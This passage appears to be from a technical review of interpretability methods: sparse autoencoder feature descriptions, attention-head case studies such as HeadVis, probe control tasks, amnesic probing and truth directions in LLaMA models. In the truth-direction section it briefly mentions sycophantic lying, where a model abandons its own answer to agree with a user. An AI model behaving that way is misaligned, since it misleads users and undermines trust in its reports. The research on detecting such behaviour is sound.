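Korznikov and colleagues used a typical procedure to describe features and test the descriptions. They gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 top examples for a feature and asked for a short description. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to guess which of 100 other passages activated the feature. Half of the passages activated it, so random guessing would score 0.50.

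They also ran a modern counterpart of the random-direction test, in which they kept parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. Ordinary autoencoders had an average description score of 0.90. A version whose directions had to stay close to random starting points scored 0.88. This control is looser than the one in the BERT study, because each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees. In a stricter version, a fixed random projection determined which passages activated each feature, and training could adjust only the threshold. About 30% of those features scored above 0.7.

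A high description score does not show that an autoencoder has learned the model's own concepts, although training seems to produce more describable features than fully random projections. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that an autoencoder with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones when researchers edited their features to control a known circuit.

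None of this tests whether a feature keeps its meaning in another corpus. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) left the stability of feature labels across domains to future work. Two other studies provide some indirect evidence that features depend on the data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) trained classifiers on autoencoder features and then changed the test texts, for example by switching the language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The classifiers often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) found that autoencoders trained on text unlike the model's own training data learned less consistent features across random starts. Neither study measured how often a feature's top examples suggest different meanings in different corpora.

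### What descriptions miss

A description based on a feature's top examples can be accurate without showing that the feature stays inactive on some texts that fit the description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new texts similar to each feature's examples, then checked how many activated the feature. Only 82 of the 1,347 features with description scores of at least 0.9 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, but the researchers had already excluded rare features and those that depended on long contexts. In a blind check, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, so poorly matched texts do not explain most of the failures. In autoencoders with more features, each feature activated on a smaller share of the new texts on average.

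The top examples in a corpus may also be far from the inputs that would activate a neuron most. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, searched for the input vector that most activated each of 924 BERT neurons. On average, the best real word produced only about 3% as much activation as the optimised vector. But the optimised vectors did not correspond to any word, so BERT would never receive them in ordinary use. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) avoids this problem by generating text. For 31% of 512 features, its best generated example produced more activation than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens. The generated examples still led to worse descriptions than the corpus examples.

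Descriptions may also be too vague to tell features apart. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found that 82.1% of 722 human-labelled features shared their label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes in Llama 3.1. They also point out that such descriptions depend only on which texts activate a feature, not on how the feature affects the model. The two can differ. In *From Input to Output* (2026), 70.7% of the features analysed were activated by one concept but promoted a different one in the model's output.

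### Attempts to make names more reliable

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives a feature several descriptions, one for each cluster of texts that activates it. It checks that the descriptions are specific by swapping them with those of other features and testing whether the scores fall. Multiple descriptions would help with neuron 221 if the texts came from all the relevant corpora.

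In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that language models now both write and grade the descriptions, with little human checking. Their tool compares descriptions from several language models and directs people to the doubtful cases. It also separates features that have no coherent pattern from those whose descriptions miss the pattern. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between models is limited evidence, because the models may share biases. The models may also see the same examples, and anyone who read only the Quora list for neuron 221 might well have concluded that it responds to song titles.

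Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a neuron's name as a statistical estimate. Their method scores every candidate concept by how well it matches the neuron on a sample of inputs, then picks the best. If the score is accuracy, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the error is no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

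for all the candidates at once, where $|C|$ is the number of candidate concepts and $n$ is the number of inputs. With 1,000 candidates, 95% confidence and a sample as large as the Quora corpus, the error would be at most 0.006. Yan and colleagues tested their methods on image models, but the formula applies equally to text.

The formula assumes that the inputs are a random sample of everything the name is supposed to cover. A sample of Quora questions, however large, could at best show what neuron 221 responds to on Quora. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing each interpretation on several datasets. This can reveal a change of meaning, but only in the kinds of text the researcher includes.

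## What an attention head does on one task and across all text

What an attention head appears to do, like the apparent meaning of neuron 221, depends on which texts researchers examine. Researchers usually pick a task, find the heads whose removal hurts the model's performance on it, and name those heads after the task. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) objects that the resulting dictionary of separate labels hides how heads relate to one another and ignores that one head can do several things. On other text, a head named for one task may do something unrelated, or something more general that includes the task as a special case.

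Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found heads that produce the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "2" after "1". They called a head a successor head if it favoured the right item for more than half of a list of numbers, days, months and letters, and they found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. But on ordinary training text, a successor head also helped to form acronyms, copy earlier words and favour numbers greater than an earlier one, so its name describes only part of what it does. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reported heads in EuroLLM, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 that serve different word relations, language pairs and grammatical phenomena.

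### Looking at a head across many texts

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that Anthropic built to study single heads over a broad range of text, and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's older models. The tool helps users find unusual heads through summary scores, then shows the texts on which a head's attention is strongest.

It also breaks down individual attention scores, with a method from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. If a sparse autoencoder splits the vector at the query position into features $f_i$ with activations $a_i$, and the vector at the key position into features $g_j$ with activations $b_j$, the score is approximately a sum over pairs of features:

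$$\text{score} \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, (W_Q f_i)\cdot(W_K g_j)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. The largest terms suggest why the head attends where it does. A similar calculation for the value and output matrices shows what it copies.

In one poem, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", which looks odd on an attention map. The largest pair of features matched an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break that follows an "ee" sound, and the head copied the line break. It was acting as an induction head, but it matched rhymes instead of repeated words. A test based on repeated words would have missed this behavior.

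The breakdown explains the score before softmax but not the final weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores too, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

### The line-width head

Anthropic researchers had previously studied an early-layer head that helps Haiku 3.5 keep track of how long a line of text is. Across ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that it did three things:

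| Behaviour | Example | Attention from | Attention to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring line width | Two successive line breaks | The later line break | The earlier line break |
| Joining split years | "1776", which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776" | "776" | "1" |
| Joining long words | "interpretability", split into "interpret" and "ability" | "ability" | "interpret" |

Most of the examples Luger and colleagues browsed fitted one of the three behaviours. To check whether the head treats these cases differently, they took the token pairs for which it produced the largest output and ran PCA on its queries, keys and outputs. All three plots showed separate clusters for the three behaviours. They had coloured the points by simple rules about the tokens, without looking at the plots, so the match between colours and clusters is good evidence that the behaviours differ inside the head. But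 the plots leave out weaker attention, where other behaviours could appear. As in embedding plots, PCA may also show variation that the model does not use, so they use it only to generate hypotheses.

Even this unusually clear head had a limit that the examples did not show. Its attention patterns suggested that it joined the two parts of any year from 1000 to 1999. Feature attributions supported this, pairing a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that followed. But when Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. They do not explain the cutoff.

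Both methods missed the cutoff because a collection of texts on which the head is active doesn't show the years on which it is inactive, and an attribution for 1776 explains the result only for that year. Finding the cutoff required changing the input systematically. That test used only one prompt, so the cutoff might fall elsewhere in other contexts.

### The answer-selection head

Kamath and colleagues had identified another head by asking Haiku 3.5 when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. At the point where the model had to answer, a small group of heads attended to the tokens of option B. The attributions paired a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question with a feature for "correct answer". Weakening the "correct answer" feature at option B and adding it to another option changed the model's choice, which gave the explanation causal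 support on this prompt. However, Kamath and colleagues warned that their labels described the heads' roles only on the prompts they had studied, and they expected the heads to have other roles elsewhere.

HeadVis includes a case study of one of these heads, and none of the head's top examples was a multiple-choice question. This did not surprise Luger and colleagues, since such questions make up a small share of text and a whole head is unlikely to handle only them. In the other cases they looked at, including a program that classifies sentiment and a conversation between two speakers, the head took content that the model had apparently marked as relevant and copied it to a position where the model was about to use it. Choosing the right option would then be one instance of a general ability to pick out what to mention next.

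Under PCA, this head's queries, keys and outputs each formed a continuous cloud, without the clusters seen in the line-width head. But the features involved in the different cases did not overlap. For example, the multiple-choice query feature never occurred together with the sentiment key feature. The head could therefore have one behaviour or many similar ones.

Luger and colleagues tried to decide between these possibilities by comparing features before and after the head's key matrix. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which are at right angles. A key matrix that adds the first two entries and ignores the third turns both into the number 1, making them identical to the head. In the real head, "correct answer" and several other features for relevant content were nearly at right angles in the running vector but close together after the key matrix. The query side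 showed the same pattern. By contrast, for the year behaviour of the line-width head, the features that interacted most strongly with a year feature were all about years.

This supports Luger and colleagues' best guess, which is that the head has a single general behaviour. They are not fully convinced, because they analysed only a handful of examples and lack a precise description to test on the rest. Almost any head that copies something useful could fit the description "copies relevant content", so examples that agree with it are weak evidence.

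### The same-set suppression head

A head in the middle layers of Haiku 3.5 attended mostly between names of places, people and teams, but it did not pair them as expected. In a text about basketball, it attended to Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although Kidd is best known as a Net. In sentences that Luger and colleagues then wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

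A follow-up test used 185 sentences, each of which listed five cities and stated that all were in a certain country, when one was not. In 98% of the sentences, attention from the country's name was stronger to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Random attention would rank the foreign city first about 20% of the time.

The head attends most to foreign cities because it lowers the scores of a country's own cities rather than raising those of foreign ones. After subtracting averages, Luger and colleagues found a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 between a country's query and the keys of its own cities, and of 0.01 between its query and the keys of cities elsewhere. In the running vector, before the head's matrices act on it, a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the matrices reverse the sign.

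On ordinary text, the rule fitted only partly. Some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out. The 98% figure is reliable for one kind of sentence, but it does not measure how much of the head's behaviour the rule explains.

One puzzling example turned out to fit. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head gave 0.87 of its attention at "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An attention map would show a thick line between two words with no apparent connection. But the largest pair of features matched Ivory Coast at "Ivory" with Zambia at "a". Luger and colleagues traced the Zambian feature to an earlier head, which attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit mentioned earlier in the text, and wrote information about Zambia into the vector at "a". This mixing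 of tokens makes lines in later layers hard to read.

To test the explanation, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia". If the head suppresses matches, attention to "a" should fall, and it did, from 0.87 to 0.08. It was 0.10 with Lusaka, Zambia's capital, and the median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. The swap is good evidence that the head responds to a mismatch with Zambia, but a mismatch alone does not explain why attention was so much higher for Ivory Coast than for the typical country. The evidence about the earlier head is less direct because it comes from examining that head's output. The researchers do not report removing that output to see whether attention to "a" falls.

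### Accounting for a head's whole role

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) estimates what share of a head's behaviour its explanation covers, which the HeadVis case studies do not. The head is L10H7, head 7 in layer 10 of the smallest GPT-2. Earlier work had found that it seemed to make the model worse on narrow tasks. In one task, a sentence about John and Mary at a shop broke off just before the name of the person Mary gave milk to, and the head lowered the score of the right answer, "John". On repeated strings of random tokens, it lowered the score of the token that would continue the repetition.

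McDougall and colleagues showed that both results are cases of a more general behaviour. When earlier layers predict that a word already in the text will appear again, L10H7 attends to the earlier occurrence and reduces the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the model might repeat "love", and suppressing that word makes "war" more likely. On average across ordinary text, the head improves the model's predictions.

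Part of the evidence comes from the head's matrices, which the researchers could test on the whole vocabulary without choosing any texts. For 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token placed it among the ten whose scores the head reduced most. For 95.7%, a prediction of the token matched that token's own key better than any other token's key. These calculations assume that each position holds information about only one token. In real text, where positions hold information about several tokens, the suppression result was slightly weaker. When the head attended substantially to a token, that token was among the ten most reduced in 78.2% of cases.

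They then removed everything from the head's direct effect on the output except copy suppression. They kept only attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model considered most likely to come next, and only the part of the output that reduced those tokens' scores. Average values replaced the rest. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions with copy suppression alone, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the same quantity with the head's whole direct effect averaged out, then

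$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

If the divergence fell from 0.1 to 0.02 when copy suppression was put back, the share would be 80%. On OpenWebText, a reproduction of GPT-2's training text, the actual share was 76.9%.

The 76.9% figure depends on the measure. Copy suppression accounted for 82% of the head's effect when measured by the average change in prediction error, but 45% when measured by the average size of the change, whether helpful or harmful. The second figure is lower partly because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel out. The head made predictions worse almost as often as it made them better. The same kind of filtering also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so zero is the wrong baseline for the 76.9%. L10H7 still had the highest share of any head tested.

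The explanation also doesn't fully specify when the head acts or how strongly. When McDougall and colleagues rebuilt its attention using only information about which words the model was predicting, they recovered 25% of its effect. Adding related words and adjusting the scores for each token raised this to 61%. Copy suppression is probably the head's main role, but it doesn't fully predict the head's attention.

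### Several behaviours in one head

L10H7 may be unusual in having one main role. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues examined all 144 heads in the same GPT-2 model and estimated that at least 90% are polysemantic, meaning they perform multiple unrelated tasks. They trained autoencoders on the output of each attention layer, found the ten features most closely associated with each head, and read the texts that activated those features.

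The estimate could be too high because an autoencoder may split one general behaviour into many specific features. Luger and colleagues point out that this can happen to succession and induction, where a feature for repeating "board" is separate from one for repeating another word. A head like the answer-selection head could therefore look polysemantic in a list of ten features even if it applies the same operation to all of them. But the list omits anything outside the top ten, so some heads could have more roles than it shows.

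A polysemantic head is also less ambiguous to later layers than a polysemantic neuron. A neuron contributes a single number along a fixed direction, and that number alone doesn't determine which of the neuron's meanings applies. A head contributes a vector, so it can write information about years in one direction and line widths in another. Later layers can process the two separately, even though an attention map draws both with the same kind of line.

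### One behaviour across several heads

A behaviour can also be spread across several heads, so no single attention map shows all of it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simpler pieces that could each cover several heads. One head in the second layer would normally be called a "previous token head", but only about 60% of its attention went to the previous token, and other heads in the layer attended to that token too. Removing one piece of the query matrix sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, so the behaviour belonged largely to the layer rather than to that one head.

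He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a replacement for attention layers that has hundreds of times as many heads, each with a much simpler output. About 25% of the new heads corresponded to parts of several original heads. One new head that predicts repetitions of "you" drew almost equally on two induction heads in Pythia-160M.

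Luger and colleagues suspect that heads share some behaviours in this way, but say they have no confirmed example in a real large language model. They are looking for a behaviour that makes no sense in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. The two "you" heads do not meet that standard, because each is recognisable as an induction head on its own. Bushnaq and colleagues have strong causal evidence of sharing, but in a very small model.

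Sharing affects ablation as well as attention maps. In another experiment on Haiku 3.5, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of heads to stop the model from repeating the name "Sally" after "Aunt". When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that later heads normally compensate for disabled ones. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 and a similar head account for 39% of such compensation in the John and Mary task. Once the heads that copy "John" are removed, these two have less copying to suppress. A head can therefore matter to a behaviour even if removing it alone changes little.

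### The case for studying single heads

If one head can have several behaviours and one behaviour can involve several heads, the head may be the wrong unit to study. Luger and colleagues accept this and expect that better units exist, but they study heads as a stand-in because nobody yet knows what those units look like. They argue that a well-understood head can be used to test new methods. A method that splits attention into simpler units should find three in the line-width head, and if it finds dozens in the answer-selection head, the method may be at fault.

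They also argue that some intuitions come only from looking, and that a few hours with the tool are often enough to find a head that illustrates an open problem. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, have since made the tool available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. This is the same argument for pictures as a source of hypotheses, but here the user can also look at many texts and type in new ones to try to refute a guess. The public version that others can build on does not include the custom-text feature.

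Several of the hypotheses remain unproven. The direct test of the line-width head would be to build three heads, one for each behaviour, and show that together they reproduce the original. Luger and colleagues have not done this, and they have not established whether other heads share any of the three behaviours. They have no description of the answer-selection head that they could check against every example, and they understand only part of the same-set suppression head. They also study one pair of tokens at a time, which could miss rules such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B".

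The case studies also cannot show how common each kind of head is. Luger and colleagues chose the line-width head because its behaviours separated cleanly, and they describe it as about the clearest example they have found.

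## The difference between encoded information and knowledge

A plot can be accurate, and its clusters can hold up on new texts, without settling whether the model knows what the clusters seem to show. "Knows" can mean at least three things:

1. The information is readable: a probe can predict it from the model's embeddings.
2. The model uses the information: removing or changing it changes the output.
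3. The model can answer with it: it gives the right answer consistently, however people word the question.

A model can meet one of these standards and fail the next. A probe can tell with 85% accuracy from BERT's final vectors whether a word begins a phrase, yet BERT predicts words just as well after researchers delete that information. A model may correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name the band when asked who played their first gig there. In a logic test of 1,200 questions, a probe could usually tell from a small Qwen3 model's vectors which half called for a NO, but this information never affected the model's answer, which was always YES.

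### Clusters, probes and random labels

When researchers colour the dots in an embedding plot by part of speech and look for separate clusters, they are checking by eye whether part of speech can be read from the vectors. A probe measures this using all the dimensions instead of two. Neither check involves the rest of the model. If the later layers don't use one of the numbers in a vector, that number has no effect on the output, but a probe could still read it perfectly and a plot could still show two clean clusters along it.

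A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. If a vector encodes which word is at its position, a large enough probe can memorise that "the" is a determiner and "cat" is a noun, whether or not the model represents parts of speech.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much probes can memorise. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might be a preposition in every sentence. ELMo, the model they studied, could not have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and its accuracy on the random tags the probe's selectivity.

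| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real tags, but the largest one does almost as well on nonsense tags. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large network scored 92.3% on the real structure and 93.0% on a random rule. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

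Two later papers criticised the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a control task always gives "love" the same tag, although it can be a noun or a verb, so the best strategy is memorisation and the task doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probes read vectors from a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, so selectivity does not cleanly separate their effects. Neither objection makes a high score meaningful without a baseline.

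Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to new shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success from a model's internal state. Because success rates differ between positions, a probe could have scored well by detecting the state's position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, with an average lead of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

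### Mapping embeddings to human-listed properties

Researchers also study what embeddings contain by predicting many properties at once. Psychologists have asked people to list properties of everyday things, such as "has four legs", and researchers train a regression to predict these lists from word embeddings. If the regression predicts them well, they often conclude that the model that produced the embeddings has learned the properties.

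Abdelhalim and colleagues repeated this procedure with BERT embeddings and three collections of human judgments. For the McRae and Buchanan collections, they compared each word's ten most strongly predicted properties with those that people had listed. For the Binder collection, which contains ratings, they used a rank correlation. They estimated a ceiling by predicting each collection from itself, then repeated the procedure with shuffled properties and with random numbers.

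| Collection | BERT embeddings | Ceiling | Shuffled properties | Ceiling for shuffled | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae (541 concepts) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan (4,436 concepts) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder (535 concepts) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

In the table, shuffled properties scored 33% to 41% as high as the real ones, which contradicts the paper's statement that they reached "nearly the same scores." Real properties also came closer to their ceiling in every collection. The controls do show that part of the score is unrelated to meaning. A shuffled property keeps its overall pattern of rare and common values, and this alone lifts the McRae score from 0.01 to 0.10.

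In another test, Abdelhalim and colleagues replaced the true categories of things with random ones and left the other properties unchanged. The McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, and they concluded that the method is insensitive to meaning. But the size of the drop depends on what share of the correct predictions were categories. If categories made up a tenth of them, losing every one would lower the score only to about 0.225. The small drop is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion unless that share is known.

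The experiment therefore supports a modest version of the first claim, that BERT's embeddings contain some information about human-listed properties, though less than the raw scores suggest. It cannot support the second claim because the embeddings came from layer 0, before any attention, and the experiment did not test what later layers do with them.

### Removing a property

The direct way to test the second claim is to delete the information and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this to BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with a new probe on what was left until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label.

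To remove a direction $w$ of length 1 from a vector $x$, one subtracts the part of $x$ that lies along it:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot w)\,w$$

For $x = (3, 1)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, the dot product is 2.6, so $x' = (3 - 1.56,\ 1 - 2.08) = (1.44, -1.08)$. The dot product of $x'$ and $w$ is 0, so a probe that reads only this direction now gets the same number for every input.

Elazar and colleagues removed six properties from BERT's last layer, one at a time, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Deleting any part of a vector can make the model's predictions worse, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

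| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11% | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 13% | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 32% | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 86% | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
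| Start of a phrase | 59% | 85% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 59% | 83% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The part-of-speech results are good evidence that BERT uses this information, since removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. When the word to be predicted was hidden, removing the information that distinguishes 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In one sentence, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate". The result for grammatical relations is less informative because removing them required deleting 738 of 768 directions, and deleting that many at random was almost as harmful.

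Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that probes could read but that did not help BERT's predictions. Probes identified them far better than chance, but removing them slightly raised BERT's accuracy. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in other settings, because in this test it could see the word it had to predict and so needed little grammar. With the word hidden, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random removal did. Removing them from certain middle layers also had some effect. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and leave traces of them in the last one.

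The method has two further weaknesses. It removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers could sometimes recover a property that was missing from an earlier one. It can also remove other information that correlates with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT back the true labels and retrained its output step. Accuracy returned to 93% or more for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%.

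### Plots that separate true from false

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) present the best-known example of a plot that seems to show knowledge. They gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and made PCA plots of the resulting vectors. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false statements formed separate groups along the first two components.

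The separation was so visible partly because the statements in each set differed in little except the names and whether they were true. Marks and Tegmark chose which vectors to plot using activation patching, which gave them a better reason than appearance. They replaced vectors from a false statement about Chicago with those from a true one about Toronto. They then plotted the vectors at the end of the statement because these were among those that moved the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE.

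True statements also tend to be more probable, so the plots might have shown probability instead of truth. Negated statements help to separate the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false. Probes trained to tell probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some sets of negated statements, so the models must encode something relevant to truth beyond probability.

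Negation also exposed a problem with the truth direction, the direction that leads from false statements to true ones. In some layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for ordinary statements about cities was at right angles to the one for negated statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents both truth and how closely two things are associated. Suppose each is a single number:

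| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 |

The step from false to true is (2, 2) for ordinary statements and (2, −2) for negated ones, so the two steps are at right angles. If association varied much more strongly than truth, the steps would point in nearly opposite directions, and if truth varied much more strongly, they would point in nearly the same direction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the two directions were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. Someone who plotted only ordinary statements would see clean clusters at each of these stages but could not tell which clusters represented truth.

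### Changing the truth direction

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models use the direction. They showed a model a false statement about the meaning of a Spanish word, added the direction to the model's vectors, and measured how much more likely the model became to label the statement TRUE. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labeled the false statement TRUE as confidently as it does a true one. For example, suppose the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE is normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones. If adding the direction raises the difference for false statements to 0.56, the effect is (0.56 + 0.8) / 1.6 = 0.85.

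They obtained directions in several ways, including logistic regression, a standard linear probe, and subtracting the average vector of the false statements from the average vector of the true ones. The table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Source of the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities, difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
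| Cities and their negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Probable and improbable text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

These experiments are much stronger evidence than the plots. A direction learned from statements about cities changed how the model judged Spanish vocabulary, which would be surprising if the direction encoded only geography. The table also confirms that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses the direction the probe finds. The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their directions had very different effects.

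In the last row, a direction learned from text that made no factual claims had much of the same effect, although probes based on it were poor at recognising truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish statements. The model clearly uses these directions, but the test cannot fully establish that they represent truth. The simple statements also cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

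### Transfer to new kinds of statement

If a model had one general representation of truth, a direction learned from one kind of statement should work on others. Researchers have disagreed about how far this holds. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that failures on negation depend more on the model than on the probe, and tests models from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) describes that paper's results as strong for simple logical changes such as negation and weaker for broad question-answering benchmarks.

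Poulis and colleagues also ran their own tests at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on statements about cities was almost perfect from layer 4. But in layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. From the middle layers on, it handled negation well. The choice of layer may therefore explain part of the earlier disagreement.

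The probe largely failed on counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on two-city lists did little better, with an AUROC of 0.57, but one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. So the five-city vectors did contain information about truth, but along a different direction from the one that worked for simpler statements. Adding "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements also changed the direction, making it almost perpendicular to the original.

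*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on seven different datasets had mostly perpendicular directions and did not transfer between datasets. Training on a mixture of tasks did not solve the problem.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest reply. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and events in fiction. They failed (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lying, where the model gives up its own answer to agree with a user. But a single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them, so the model had a general truth direction that probes trained on one kind of statement had missed.

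This seems to contradict the earlier result on mixed training, possibly because the researchers asked different questions in the two studies. Poulis and colleagues class the seven-dataset study with work on whether a model's own answers are correct, whereas most of Ying and colleagues' data are statements written in advance.

Ying and colleagues also show that perpendicular directions are weak evidence of separate representations. Suppose two probes have the directions (1, 5) and (1, −5), but the second number in the model's vectors is almost the same for every input. The probes' cosine similarity is −0.92, yet they rank the inputs almost identically, because only the first number varies much. Ying and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each direction by how much the vectors vary along it. The corrected similarity explained 98% of the differences in how well probes transferred, compared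 with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a model would learn such a direction. It describes a one-layer transformer trained on data in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions of what came next. The full process has been traced only in a toy model.

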